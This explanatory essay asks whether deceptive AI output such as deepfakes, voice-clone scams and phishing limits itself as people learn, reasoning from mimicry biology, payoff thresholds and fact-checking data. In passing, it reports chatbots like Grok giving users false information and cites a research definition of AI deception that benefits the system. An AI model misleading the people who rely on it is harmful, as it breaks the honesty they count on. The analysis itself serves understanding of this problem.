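# Does human learning make deceptive AI outputs self-limiting as they become common?

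## What the question means

The idea that AI deception might limit itself rests on the claim that a trick stops working once everyone has met it. Someone who has seen a dozen faked videos of politicians will look harder at the next one or scroll past it. If enough people react that way, each new fake fools fewer of them, and eventually making fakes is no longer worth the effort. Biologists see a similar pattern in harmless animals that imitate dangerous ones, because the imitation protects them less as imitators become more common. Whether people respond to AI-made content in the same way is partly a matter of evidence. The answer also depends on which outcome is expected to fall, because the success of a single fake, the number of people fooled and the damage done can move in different directions.

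### What counts as deceptive AI output

Deceptive AI output is AI-generated content that tends to cause false beliefs. Sometimes a person directs the system to produce it, as a scammer does, and sometimes the system misleads its own user without anyone intending it to.

Faked video is a familiar kind of deceptive AI output. *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, concerns a clip in which a woman appears to argue that churches should stop ringing their bells on Sunday mornings because they disturb Muslims. In a typical voice-cloning scam, a mother gets a call from what sounds like her son, saying that he has crashed a car and needs money within the hour. The caller has built the voice from a short recording, perhaps one the son posted himself. Phishing emails, which appear to come from a trusted sender and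 are sent to get a password or a payment, are older than AI, but a language model can write one that is fluent and fits its target. An accounts clerk might get an email that names the right supplier, refers to last month's order and asks her to pay into a new bank account.

A chatbot can mislead its user with no scammer involved. People on the social network X often ask Grok, the site's chatbot, whether a doubtful post is true. In September 2025, Grok wrongly claimed that a police video of the "Unite the Kingdom" rally was from 2020, according to Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). When Full Fact (2026) later asked several chatbots about fakes and false claims circulating online, multiple models gave misinformation, even about items the charity had already published on.

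Researchers define deception differently. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it by its effect on whoever receives the signal, regardless of whether the system intends anything. It also requires that the receiver's resulting action actually or potentially benefit the system, and it excludes hallucination, meaning AI output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source material. Grok's mistake about the date would probably fall outside this definition. The broader definition covers it because a user who relied on the wrong date has the same reason to trust Grok less next time, whatever produced the error. The broader definition still excludes AI-made content that misleads nobody, such as an obvious cartoon, and false content that involves no AI, such as old footage with a new caption.

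### Coral snakes and kingsnakes

The eastern coral snake of the southeastern United States is venomous and has red, yellow and black bands. The scarlet kingsnake, which shares part of its range, has similarly coloured bands but no venom. Predators that avoid coral snakes tend to avoid the kingsnake too, so it gets some of the protection of venom without producing any. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, after Henry Walter Bates, the English naturalist who described it in Amazonian butterflies in the early 1860s.

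The kingsnake is the mimic, the sender of a false signal that resembles an honest one. The coral snake is the imitated species, which biologists call the "model", a confusing term in a discussion that includes AI models. The receiver is whoever reads the signal and acts on it. In this example that is a hawk, and in the human case it is a viewer, a chatbot user or the clerk with the email.

Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of deceptive items among all the items of the same apparent kind that a receiver meets. If a hawk comes across ten banded snakes in a season and four of them are kingsnakes, prevalence for that hawk is 40 per cent. As prevalence rises, a predator that attacks a banded snake is more likely to get a meal and less likely to be bitten, so the bands become a weaker warning. The review *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* states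 that mimicry becomes less effective as mimics become more common relative to the species they imitate. When a strategy works less well as it becomes more common, the pattern is called negative frequency dependence.

In *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022) report the pattern in a wild population of harmless sea snakes near Noumea, New Caledonia, which come in black, banded and intermediate forms. Over 18 consecutive years of surveys, the number of recruits (newborns and immigrants) of each form rose in years when that form was unusually rare and fell when it was unusually common. These counts fit the mimicry explanation but do not by themselves prove that predators' learning was the cause.

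Self-limiting deception can still be common. Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes*, mapped more than 1,000 snake species across the Americas. Mimics outnumbered coral snakes in 70 per cent of the map cells where coral snakes live, and a given locality held two to six times as many mimic species as coral snake species. The team still concluded that coral snakes drive the mimicry, because harmless banded snakes are most diverse where coral snakes live. Negative frequency dependence means that protection weakens as mimics spread, but it doesn't specify how many mimics it takes to eliminate that protection. The number may be very high when a wrong guess can kill the predator.

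The comparison with people also needs adjusting, because a banded snake's signal warns others away, while a cloned voice invites its target closer. Biologists call deception that lures its victim "aggressive mimicry". For example, females of one firefly species copy the mating signals of another and eat the males that respond. Whether a signal repels or lures affects who gets the chance to learn. A hawk fooled by the kingsnake's bands stays away, so it never discovers the bluff. With a scam call, the person who is fooled and pays may discover the fraud afterwards, while someone who hangs up may never know whether the call was real.

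### Three things that could fall

"Self-limiting" means held back by its own spread, and people apply the term to at least three quantities. The narrowest is the share of deceptive items that succeed, such as scam calls that get money. A second is the total number of people deceived. The broadest is total harm, including harm to honest communication, as when a customer deletes a real warning from the bank.

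An invented example shows how these can differ. A town's residents receive 9,000 genuine messages from their banks each year and a varying number of fakes. Each successful fake deceives a different person and costs £100. Each genuine message that a resident wrongly ignores costs £20.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake messages | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Prevalence of fakes | 10% | 53% | 53% |
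| Success rate of each fake | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |
| People deceived | 100 | 300 | 50 |
| Genuine messages ignored | 90 (1%) | 900 (10%) | 3,600 (40%) |
| Total cost | £11,800 | £48,000 | £77,000 |

Three times as many people lose money in the second year as in the first, even though each fake is less than a third as effective. Someone who tracked only the success rate would conclude that residents had learned and the scam was dying. The number of people deceived is the number of fakes multiplied by the success rate, so when volume rises tenfold, the success rate has to fall below a tenth of its old level before fewer people are deceived. That happens in the third year, when only 50 residents fall for a fake. But the total cost is the highest of the three years, because residents now also ignore four in ten genuine messages.

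The pattern of the second year could plausibly occur with AI, since a sender who pays almost nothing per message can make up for a lower success rate by sending more messages.

Harm also varies from one fake to the next, so the flat £100 is a simplification. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, assessed 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. The analysts judged that 46 had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific consequences such as social unrest, financial loss or damage to health, and that the other 66 had very little or none. The 112 are a snapshot, so the proportion may not hold for AI fakes in general. Still, if the fakes that stop working are mostly those with little potential for harm, the number of people deceived could fall a long way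 with little effect on harm.

### Doubting better and doubting more

Fakes can succeed less often because people have become better at spotting them, or because people have become more suspicious of everything. Psychologists distinguish between the two using signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence.

Suppose a cashier checks £20 notes by feel. Refusing a forged note is a hit, and refusing a genuine one is a false alarm. At first she refuses 60 of every 100 forgeries and 10 of every 100 genuine notes. Then her manager warns her that forgeries are circulating. The following week she refuses 80 of every 100 forgeries, which looks like progress, but she also refuses 25 of every 100 genuine notes.

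Her criterion, meaning how much suspicion she needs before she refuses a note, has dropped, but her discrimination, the ability to tell forged notes from genuine ones, has not changed. Researchers measure discrimination as d′ ("d-prime"), which is zero for someone who is guessing and rises as the gap between hits and false alarms widens. Hers is about 1.5 in both weeks because she is no better at feeling the difference. If the shop then buys an ultraviolet lamp, and she refuses 80 forgeries in 100 but only 5 genuine notes in 100, her d′ rises to about 2.5.

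A drop in the success rate of AI fakes is weak evidence that people have learned to recognise them, because people may have become more suspicious of everything. Suppose a shopkeeper now accepts only one forged banknote in five. He might be using a lamp that reveals forgeries, or a warning might have made him reject more notes of every kind, including those of honest customers. Researchers can't separate these explanations by showing participants only fakes. They also need to include genuine items and count how many the participants reject. Spillover occurs when experience of fakes, or warnings about them, makes people disbelieve honest items. It may also increase the liar's dividend, which is the benefit a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake.

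How wary people should be of a video or a phone call depends partly on what share of them are fake. If one banknote in a thousand is forged, a cashier who turns away a quarter of honest customers does the shop far more damage than the forgers do, but the same caution may well be justified if half the notes are forged.

### How common AI fakes are

The firmest recent numbers come from fact-checkers. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reported in October that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the British charity checks. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found a higher share in a sample of 3,876 claims that fact-checking organisations around the world examined in 2026, of which 1,229 (32 per cent) involved content that AI had generated or manipulated. The gap may not mean much, because the second count includes manipulated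 content and the two draw on different countries.

The trend is hard to establish. Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those from October 2025, though it described the comparison as anecdotal rather than a rigorous count. It published a little over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, or about 60 a month, so 27 would be more than 40 per cent of an average month's output. That is well above the later figure of nearly a quarter, but the difference is not good evidence of a decline, because suspected involvement is a looser test than AI-generated falsehood and October 2025 may have been an unusual month.

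None of these shares measures how common AI fakes are in what people see, because fact-checkers don't sample what people see. They choose claims that look doubtful and seem important. Full Fact (2026) describes its subject as claims in public debate that are of public interest. If a feed of a million posts contained 300 AI fakes and 900 other false posts, a fact-checker who examined only the false posts, and all of them, would report that a quarter were AI fakes. Yet only three in every ten thousand posts in the feed would be AI fakes. The fact-checker would report the same share if the feed contained 100,000 AI fakes and 300,000 other false posts, although one in ten posts would then be an AI fake.

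The number of fact checks also doesn't reflect audience size, since a check counts once whether 200 people saw the item or two million did. Much deceptive AI output never reaches a fact-checker, because a cloned voice on the telephone, a phishing email or a chatbot's wrong answer usually reaches one person in private. Among the public material that fact-checkers do see, misleading use of genuine information is more common than fabrication, according to the charity's annual report as relayed in Newswav's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’*.

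Pollsters ask people about their exposure. In a poll for the think tank Demos, reported in The Independent's *UK faces ‘democratic emergency’ as 16 million see political deepfakes online* (2026), 30 per cent of UK adults said they had come across political deepfakes (realistic fakes of people or events) or AI-generated content online before that spring's local elections. Sixteen per cent said they had seen political deepfakes more than five times. But people can report only what they thought was fake, so their answers leave out the most convincing fakes and probably include some genuine clips. The answers also don't show what share of the posts people saw were deepfakes, since someone who saw six among 50 posts would give the same answer as someone who saw six among 50,000.

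There are only guesses for the internet as a whole. Hany Farid, a leading expert on deepfakes, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. His guess is more informed than most, but as a specialist in manipulated images he probably sees an unusual sample of what is online, and "fake" can include much besides misleading AI output.

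Knowing the exact share of fakes across the whole internet would be of limited use to any one person, because the share depends on the kind of message and the channel it comes through. It may be well over half among calls in which someone claiming to be a son urgently needs money sent to a stranger's account, but it is close to zero among a son's ordinary calls home.

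## How predators' learning limits mimics in theory

If a kingsnake copied a coral snake perfectly, a hawk couldn't tell from the bands whether a snake was dangerous. It could still make good decisions about when to attack if it knew how often banded snakes are harmless. Theorists of mimicry have worked out how common harmless look-alikes must be before attacking is worth the risk, and how a predator that doesn't know their frequency at first might learn to act as if it did.

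### When attacking a look-alike pays

Let m be the share of look-alikes that are harmless. Eating a harmless one gains the predator b, attacking a dangerous one costs it c, and leaving the animal alone earns nothing. Over many attacks, a share m bring in b and the remaining 1 − m cost c, so an average attack is worth mb − (1 − m)c. That is more than zero when

m > c/(b + c).

If a bad bite cancels out the benefit of one good meal (b = 1, c = 1), the threshold is 0.5, and the predator should attack once more than half of the look-alikes are harmless. If it cancels out four meals, the threshold is 0.8. If it cancels out nineteen, the threshold is 0.95, so attacking only breaks even when 19 in every 20 look-alikes are harmless. A very dangerous imitated species can therefore protect mimics that greatly outnumber it.

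Under this rule, protection holds until mimics reach a threshold share of look-alikes, then disappears. With c = 4, the predator should avoid all look-alikes whether mimics make up 10 or 70 per cent of them, but a rise from 79 to 81 per cent removes the protection of both the mimics and the species they imitate. Real populations of predators probably respond more gradually, because a hungry hawk and a well-fed one have different thresholds.

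The same arithmetic applies to poor mimics. If a predator is 90 per cent sure that a snake is a harmless mimic, it should still leave the snake alone when c is 19. Hypotheses of this kind are called "relaxed selection", and *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* sets out the version in which the pressure on mimics to be accurate weakens as attacking the imitated species becomes more harmful to the predator.

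*Learning to avoid aposematic prey* (Lynn, 2005) gives a more general formula for prey with warning colours. It assigns a value to each of four outcomes: attacking a good animal, leaving a good one, attacking a bad one and leaving a bad one. It weights these values by how common each kind of prey is and how likely the predator is to attack it. When the predator can't tell the two kinds apart and leaving either kind alone has zero value, the formula reduces to the inequality above.

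A predator that leaves the prey alone, though, can usually eat something else. If that other meal is worth a, attacking is the better choice only when m exceeds (c + a)/(b + c). With b = 1 and c = 4, another meal worth 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. If the other meal is worth as much as the mimic, the threshold reaches 1, and attacking is never the better choice, however common mimics are.

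Kokko, Mappes and Lindström, in *Alternative prey can change model–mimic dynamics between parasitism and mutualism*, modelled this trade-off in terms of survival. Their predator is starving, fit or poisoned, and it either eats everything it catches or refuses all prey with warning colours. They drew the model's settings at random until they had 100 cases in which adding a mimic made a cautious predator start eating warningly coloured prey, and 100 in which it made an indiscriminate predator stop. The second result is possible because some of the mimics were toxic. A starving predator that missed another meal had a median 55 per cent chance of dying in the first group and 8 per cent in the second. Mimics tended to undermine the warning where a missed meal was more likely to kill a starving predator.

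### How a predator learns from its meals

No hawk is told the value of m, so it has to learn from the animals it eats. The usual rule is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

The estimate is what the predator expects a look-alike to be worth, and α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the predator remembers only its last meal. With α = 0.1, each meal moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the value of that meal. Without new meals, forgetting moves the estimate back towards what an inexperienced predator would expect.

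Honma, Takakura and Nishida (2008), in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, built a simulation on rules of this kind, and the following example uses its settings. Food values run from 0 to 1. The dangerous species being imitated is worth 0.2 and a tasty mimic 0.8, α is 0.5, and at each time step forgetting closes 2 per cent of the gap between the bird's estimate and 1. The bird attacks a look-alike only if its estimate is at least 0.5, the value of its other food. If a young bird starts with an estimate of 1 and meets one of the dangerous species, its estimate falls to 1 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.6, and forgetting then raises it to 0.608.

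| Step | Animal the bird meets | Estimate before | What the bird does | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous | 1.000 | Eats it | 0.608 |
| 2 | Mimic | 0.608 | Eats it | 0.710 |
| 3 | Dangerous | 0.710 | Eats it | 0.466 |
| 4 | Mimic | 0.466 | Leaves it | 0.477 |
| 5 | Mimic | 0.477 | Leaves it | 0.487 |
| 6 | Dangerous | 0.487 | Leaves it | 0.497 |
| 7 | Mimic | 0.497 | Leaves it | 0.507 |
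| 8 | Mimic | 0.507 | Eats it | 0.661 |

Between steps 4 and 7 the bird passes up three harmless mimics and learns nothing from them, because it learns only from what it eats. Its estimate rises in those steps only because it forgets. A bird with a perfect memory would never have tried another look-alike after step 3, even if every dangerous animal in the area had since died out.

*Survival benefits in mimicry* (Mikaberidze and Haque, 2008) applies a similar rule to the probability of attack. Each kind of prey has a probability with which a fully trained predator would attack it, and every meal moves the predator's current attack probability part of the way towards that value. If the mimic is a perfect copy and the predator never forgets, the attack probability settles at the average of the two values, weighted by how common each kind of prey is. For example, if a trained predator would attack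 the imitated species 10 per cent of the time and the mimic 70 per cent of the time, it ends up attacking 40 per cent of look-alikes when the two are equally common and 55 per cent when mimics are three times as common. The mimics still lose protection as they spread, but gradually, with no threshold at which the predator's behaviour suddenly changes.

Mikaberidze and Haque measured the benefit of mimicry by comparing the attack rate on a disguised mimic with the rate on the same animal undisguised. For a mimic that a trained predator would always eat, one set of their values implies that the disguise cuts attacks by a factor of 2.2 when mimics are extremely rare, 2.6 when they are a tenth of look-alikes and 1.7 when they are half. Extremely rare mimics benefit less than those at a tenth because predators seldom meet such a rare animal and forget that it is good to eat, so it needs a disguise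 less. But the attack rate on disguised mimics still rises as they become more common, from 22 per cent to 27 and then 54.

### Whether more mimics always weaken the warning

On the classical view, each additional harmless mimic increases the danger to every animal with the pattern. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* gives the example of female damselflies that look like males, which may help them avoid time-consuming matings. This mimicry depends on such females being rare relative to real males.

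In the classical view, look-alikes that are all nasty to eat, by contrast, benefit one another. *Evolution of Diversity in Warning Color and Mimicry* (Mallet and Joron, 1999) explains Fritz Müller's 1879 proposal that predators kill a fixed number of such animals while learning to avoid their pattern. If that number is ten, predators kill 10 per cent of a population of 100 but only 1 per cent of a population of 1,000. When two nasty species share a pattern, these deaths are split between them, so each loses fewer animals than it would alone.

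James Huheey's model, from the 1960s and 1970s, ruled out this mutual benefit. His predator attacks a nasty animal once and then refuses a fixed number of look-alikes before trying again. Suppose it refuses nine. With no mimics, it attacks one look-alike in ten. If half are harmless mimics, it needs two attacks on average to hit a nasty one, so it attacks 2 in every 11, or 18 per cent. If nine in ten are mimics, it attacks 10 in every 19, or 53 per cent. Only the proportions matter, because doubling the numbers of both species just makes the predator work through its nine refusals twice as fast.

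Critics objected that animals forget over time, not each time they decline a meal. Michael Speed's 1993 simulation used forgetting over time, along with rules for learning and motivation drawn from psychology. In it, two equally nasty species that look alike can help each other. But trained predators keep attacking a fixed fraction of each kind of prey, and the fraction is larger for milder prey, so a mildly nasty mimic can raise the attack rate on a much nastier species it resembles. This is called quasi-Batesian mimicry.

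Mallet and Joron doubted that assumption. They thought it unlikely that predators would settle into attacking a fixed fraction of nasty prey, however many there were, unless that fraction was zero. They also pointed out that if the predator in such a model has a perfect memory, nasty species can no longer help each other at all, which is odd because one would expect better memory to make shared warnings work better. Quasi-Batesian mimicry may still occur, and Rowland, Mappes and colleagues later reported evidence for it in *Mimicry between unequally defended prey can be parasitic* (2010).

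Honma and colleagues argued that the details of learning matter less than what else there is to eat. They simulated 5,000 predators for 1,000 time steps under each set of conditions, varying the value of other food, the learning rate and the numbers of mimics. When other food was worth at least as much as a tasty mimic (0.8 on their scale), adding mimics didn't raise the risk to the imitated species. When it was worth between 0.4 and 0.8, very tasty mimics raised the risk, but moderately tasty ones lowered it. The classical division between harmful and helpful mimics appeared only in a narrow range when food was scarcer still, and quasi-Batesian mimicry appeared only when there was almost nothing else to eat. Changing the learning rate, or letting it vary with the strength of the experience, made much less difference.

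In the worked example, suppose that other food is worth 0.8 and that forgetting has just brought a bird's estimate for look-alikes back up to that level. If the next look-alike it attacks is a mimic worth 0.8, the estimate doesn't change. The first dangerous animal it attacks cuts the estimate to 0.5, and forgetting takes about 45 more steps to restore it. If the bird meets a dangerous animal on one step in five, it passes about nine of them in that time for each one it attacks, so each has a roughly one in ten risk of attack, regardless of how many mimics there are. If the imitated species becomes twice as common, the bird passes 18 for each one it attacks, and the risk falls to about one in nineteen. The mimics also benefit, because the bird spends more of its time refusing everything with the pattern.

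When other food is worth only 0.5, mimics harm the dangerous animals they resemble. A bird whose estimate of the prey's value is at that threshold stays away for about 12 steps after eating a dangerous animal. If it eats a mimic first, its estimate rises to about 0.65, and it then stays away for only about 6 steps after eating a dangerous animal.

This explains the simulation's other main result, that the absolute density of the imitated species mattered more than its ratio to the mimics. Huheey's predator loses its caution by meeting look-alikes, so extra mimics make this happen sooner. In the simulation, the predator's caution fades with time, and extra mimics don't make it fade faster.

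When Honma and colleagues instead held the total number of prey constant, so that each added mimic replaced a dangerous animal, the risk to the imitated species rose even with plentiful other food. They suggest this is why many earlier experiments found that mimics caused harm. The simulation leaves out growth in the number of predators. Kokko and colleagues note that plentiful edible mimics can support a larger predator population, which could hurt the imitated species even if each predator is as cautious as before.

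Still, the simulation undermines the idea that mimicry must limit itself. If predators have plenty of other food and dangerous animals stay as common as before, mimics can become more numerous without each one becoming less likely to fool a predator, so the total number of successful deceptions grows. On this account, the main limit on harmless mimics is hunger, which forces predators to risk attacking them.

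### The same rule for people

A person who gets a message can accept it, by believing it or doing what it asks, or refuse it. Suppose that accepting an honest message gains B, accepting a fake costs C and refusing either earns nothing. If p is the prevalence of fakes and the person can't tell them from honest messages, an average acceptance is worth (1 − p)B − pC. Accepting therefore pays as long as

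p < B/(B + C).

For a text message offering a small refund, B might be 1 and C might be 4, because a thief who gets the card details can take more than the refund is worth. The threshold is 0.2, so the recipient should ignore such messages once more than a fifth of them are fake. For someone waiting for a hospital to call with an appointment, B might be 4 and C might be 1, if a nuisance call wastes only a minute. She should keep answering unknown numbers until four in five of those calls are a nuisance.

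If refusing an honest message also does damage, R, the threshold becomes (B + R)/(B + R + C). In the invented town described earlier, a successful fake cost £100 and an ignored genuine message £20, so residents who couldn't tell them apart should have stopped trusting bank messages once more than one in six was fake. Fakes made up 10 per cent of these messages in the first year and 53 per cent in the second. For residents who could partly tell them apart, the right response would depend on how suspicious each message looked.

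Checking a message is often better than accepting or refusing it outright. A mother who gets a call in her son's voice, for example, can hang up and ring his number. If a check takes effort k and always reveals the truth, it is better than accepting when pC exceeds k, and better than refusing when (1 − p)B exceeds k. With B = 1, C = 4 and k = 0.1, checking is the best choice when between 2.5 and 90 per cent of messages are fake. Without a check, the same person should start refusing messages once 20 per cent are fake. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* describes a similar option for birds, which may taste a suspect animal to find out whether it is defended when its appearance has become unreliable.

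An easy check lets honest senders keep some of their audience even when fakes are common. A comparable change can evolve in animals. According to *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*, which applies one mathematical framework to mimicry from viruses to human society, too many mimics can make a signal so unreliable that selection favours better ways of telling senders apart over continued reliance on it.

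### Why caution helps the kingsnake and hurts the scammer

The formulas for predators and people look alike, but high stakes have opposite effects on the deceiver. If the worst mistake does nineteen times as much harm as a success does good, a predator should avoid look-alikes until 95 per cent are harmless, whereas a person should stop accepting messages once 5 per cent are fake. The danger makes both more cautious. This protects a kingsnake, because a cautious hawk leaves it alone, but works against a scammer, who needs the bank customer to accept the message.

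Good alternatives have the same effect. Plentiful other food protects a harmless mimic because the predator doesn't need to risk attacking it. Similarly, a bank customer who can get what she needs at a branch can ignore text messages. Suppose that B = 4, C = 1 and the alternative is worth 2. Accepting a message is then worthwhile only if p is below (4 − 2)/(4 + 1), or 0.4, compared with 0.8 without the alternative.

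Some human deceptions resemble the kingsnake's bands because they exploit the danger of ignoring a true alarm. Examples include a fake evacuation order and a call from someone posing as a son who needs money within the hour. Suppose B = 1 and C = 4, but ignoring a real emergency would cause a loss of 19. The threshold rises from 0.2 to 20/24, or about 0.83, so a parent who cannot check may be right to respond even if most such calls are fraudulent. High stakes therefore protect a fake only when the danger is in ignoring a real message, since greater danger in believing a fake makes people less tolerant of fakes.

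The other difference is that a person fooled by a scam can learn from the loss, while a hawk fooled by the kingsnake's bands never discovers the bluff. The loss makes the scam closer to aggressive mimicry, although a male firefly that answers a false mating signal is eaten before it can use what it learned.

Flowers that offer no reward are a closer match for frauds that people survive. Some orchids attract insects with showy flowers but give them no nectar, and pollinators quickly learn to avoid them after fruitless visits, according to *More Than Color*. Biologists therefore expect common forms of a deceptive flower to reproduce less well than rare ones, as *Does the Rarity of a Flower's Scent Phenotype in a Deceptive Orchid* explains. They expect the reverse for flowers that provide nectar, because insects return to a familiar form that has fed them.

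But an insect may learn to avoid only flowers that look like the one that deceived it. *A cognitive analysis of deceptive pollination* describes stingless bees that visited artificial flowers in the colours of a deceptive orchid. The bees learned to avoid empty flowers of one colour, then preferred flowers of a clearly different colour that were also empty. They also gave up on a patch of empty flowers sooner when the flowers were all one colour than when they were several colours. Similarly, a person who has learned to distrust emails about unpaid parcels might still trust a cloned voice.

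In principle, then, deception of people could limit itself more strongly than the kingsnake's mimicry does, because each successful fake can make its victim less likely to accept the next. A hypothetical woman deletes all unexpected messages for 30 days after each fraud she falls for, then trusts everything again until the next fake arrives. The table shows how her average year changes as the number of fakes grows.

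| Fakes sent to her | Frauds she falls for in a year | Share of fakes that succeed | Share of honest messages she reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 30 days | 6 | 50% | 50% |
| One every 3 days | 11 | 9% | 9% |
| Ten every 3 days | 12 | 1% | 1% |

A hundredfold increase in fakes cuts each one's success rate from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. The number of frauds doubles and then levels off at about one a month, because nobody can cheat her for 30 days after each one. Total harm may keep rising, since she eventually misses almost all of the honest messages sent to her. Few people switch so sharply between trust and refusal, but anyone who becomes more wary after a loss and can't tell fake messages from honest ones would show a milder version of the pattern.

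Her refusals would also delay any recovery of trust. The bird in the earlier example learned nothing from the mimics it avoided, and deleting honest messages likewise keeps her from learning that most senders are genuine. If the fakes stopped, she would find out only after her wariness had faded enough for her to open a message.

The theory assumes that the victim notices each deception. A bee can tell that a flower is empty as soon as it looks for nectar, and a customer will usually notice that money is missing from her account. But someone who believes a faked video of a politician may never come across anything that contradicts it. In that case, the video affects her learning as a good meal affects a predator's, making her more willing to trust the next one.

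## What mimicry experiments found

The payoff rule predicts that predators should avoid look-alikes until harmless ones pass a threshold share. Experimenters have tested this by giving caged birds food with real and false warning signals in fixed proportions, by leaving replica snakes and butterflies out for wild predators, and by asking people to hunt invented animals on a screen. Most experiments found that mimics lose protection as they become common, but the share at which this happened varied widely. In a few experiments, the share of mimics hardly mattered.

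### Starlings, great tits and bitter prey

Jane Van Zandt Brower published the classic cage experiment in 1960, as the fourth of her *Experimental Studies of Mimicry*. She painted a green band on mealworms, then dipped some in bitter quinine and others in water. Starlings couldn't tell the two apart by sight, so the water-dipped mealworms were perfect mimics. She gave different birds different proportions of mimics. The last column of the table multiplies the first two to give the number of mimics that escaped per 100 green-banded mealworms offered.

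| Mimics' share of look-alikes | Share of mimics the starlings refused | Mimics that escaped per 100 look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 80% | 8 |
| 30% | about 80% | 24 |
| 60% | about 80% | 48 |
| 90% | 17% | 15 |

Mimics stayed protected until they were a large majority. Up to 60 per cent, each mimic's chance of escaping stayed the same while the number of successful deceptions rose sixfold. Both fell when the share of mimics rose further. If the starlings followed the payoff rule, a threshold between 60 and 90 per cent means that the harm from eating a bitter mealworm was between 1.5 and 9 times the benefit of eating an edible one.

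Only two birds were tested in the 90 per cent condition. If both met the same number of mimics, their average refusal rate of 17 per cent means that neither refused more than about a third, so one unusual bird doesn't explain the drop. But two birds are too few to show where between 60 and 90 per cent the protection failed, or whether it failed suddenly.

In *Imperfect Batesian mimicry* (1997), Mappes, Alatalo and Lindström tested mimics that differed slightly from the prey they imitated. They gave great tits one prey item at a time, in random order, and used a warning signal new to the birds. They also varied how common the distasteful prey were and how bad they tasted. Mimics and distasteful prey both survived better when there were fewer mimics. The distasteful prey also survived better the worse they tasted, as the payoff rule predicts.

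The higher death rate among the distasteful prey is the animal form of spillover. Their signal was as honest as before, but the birds attacked more of them because more of their lookalikes were good to eat.

Honma and colleagues argued that experiments with a fixed total of prey may overstate the harm mimics do to defended prey. In another experiment, great tits met the same number of well-defended prey whether or not edible mimics were added. The mimics provoked extra attacks on the defended prey, but the risk of death for each defended animal didn't rise overall, because the birds spread their attacks over more prey.

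That kind of dilution is unlikely to help an honest human sender, because a customer who has stopped trusting messages from her bank can delete any number of them, whereas a bird can eat only so many mealworms in a morning.

The availability of other food also mattered, as the simulations had suggested. Lindström, Alatalo and colleagues (2004), in *The Effect of Alternative Prey on the Dynamics of Imperfect Batesian and Müllerian Mimicries*, found that birds weeded out imperfect mimics when other prey were scarce. When other prey were plentiful, the birds put less pressure on those mimics and learned to avoid the imitated prey faster.

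### Replica snakes and paper butterflies

In a cage, an experimenter can set the proportion of mimics exactly, but the bird risks nothing worse than a nasty taste. David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig studied mimicry in the wild, among the venomous coral snakes of the American South and Southwest and the kingsnakes that mimic them. The University of Texas at Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) describes how they placed about 1,200 plasticine snakes at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas, 22 with coral snakes and 18 without. Plasticine keeps tooth marks, so the team could see which replicas a fox, raccoon or bear had bitten.

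The snake replicas were tied to nails in groups of three, one with a kingsnake's rings, one with the same colours in lengthwise stripes, and one plain brown. The striped replica tested whether predators simply avoid bright colours. Karin Pfennig scored the bites without knowing where each replica had been, according to Endeavors, the research magazine of the University of North Carolina. If predators had ignored the patterns, a third of the attacks would have been on the ringed replicas. In Arizona, the ringed replicas received about 13 per cent of attacks where coral snakes live and about 50 per cent outside the coral snakes' range. In North Carolina, they received about 65 per cent outside the range. Wong's *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics* quotes David Pfennig's figures for the Carolinas as about 50 per cent outside the range and 6 per cent inside it. The two accounts differ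 on the Carolina figure outside the range, but both show a large difference between areas with and without coral snakes.

The figures outside the range are well above a third, so predators there attacked ringed snakes more than the others. A mimic that no longer frightens predators may be worse off than a plain brown snake because it is easier to see.

Attacks on the ringed replicas increased gradually towards the north and at higher altitudes, as coral snakes became rarer, rather than jumping suddenly as the simplest version of the payoff rule implies. But this experiment is weak evidence about learning. Karin Pfennig thought that the predators had probably inherited their caution, because an animal seldom survives a coral snake's bite to learn from it. Some learning may also be involved, because predators in the mountains of southeastern Arizona behaved differently at sites no more than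 about three miles apart, a distance a bear or a coyote can easily walk. People have had no time to evolve a response to AI fakes, so any adjustment must come from their own learning or someone else's.

Birds that hunt butterflies usually survive their mistakes, which makes them a closer comparison. Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, studied a tropical butterfly, *Adelpha serpa*, that closely resembles a relative, *Adelpha iphiclus*. The relative is probably toxic, because its caterpillars feed on plants rich in alkaloids. The researchers recorded 84 of the imitated species and one mimic at a site in Ecuador, and 36 of the imitated species and 22 mimics in Costa Rica. In each country, they put out 500 paper butterflies of each species for four days, along with 500 copies of an edible species. All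 had plasticine bodies to record beak marks.

| Paper butterflies that birds attacked, out of 500 | Imitated species | Mimic | Edible species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador (mimics about 1% of look-alikes) | 10 | 9 | 17 |
| Costa Rica (mimics 38% of look-alikes) | 30 | 56 | 52 |

The birds in Ecuador treated the mimic like the species it imitates, but those in Costa Rica treated it like food. Finkbeiner and colleagues concluded that a 38 per cent share of mimics was enough to break the mimicry down, whereas Brower's starlings were still fooled at 60 per cent.

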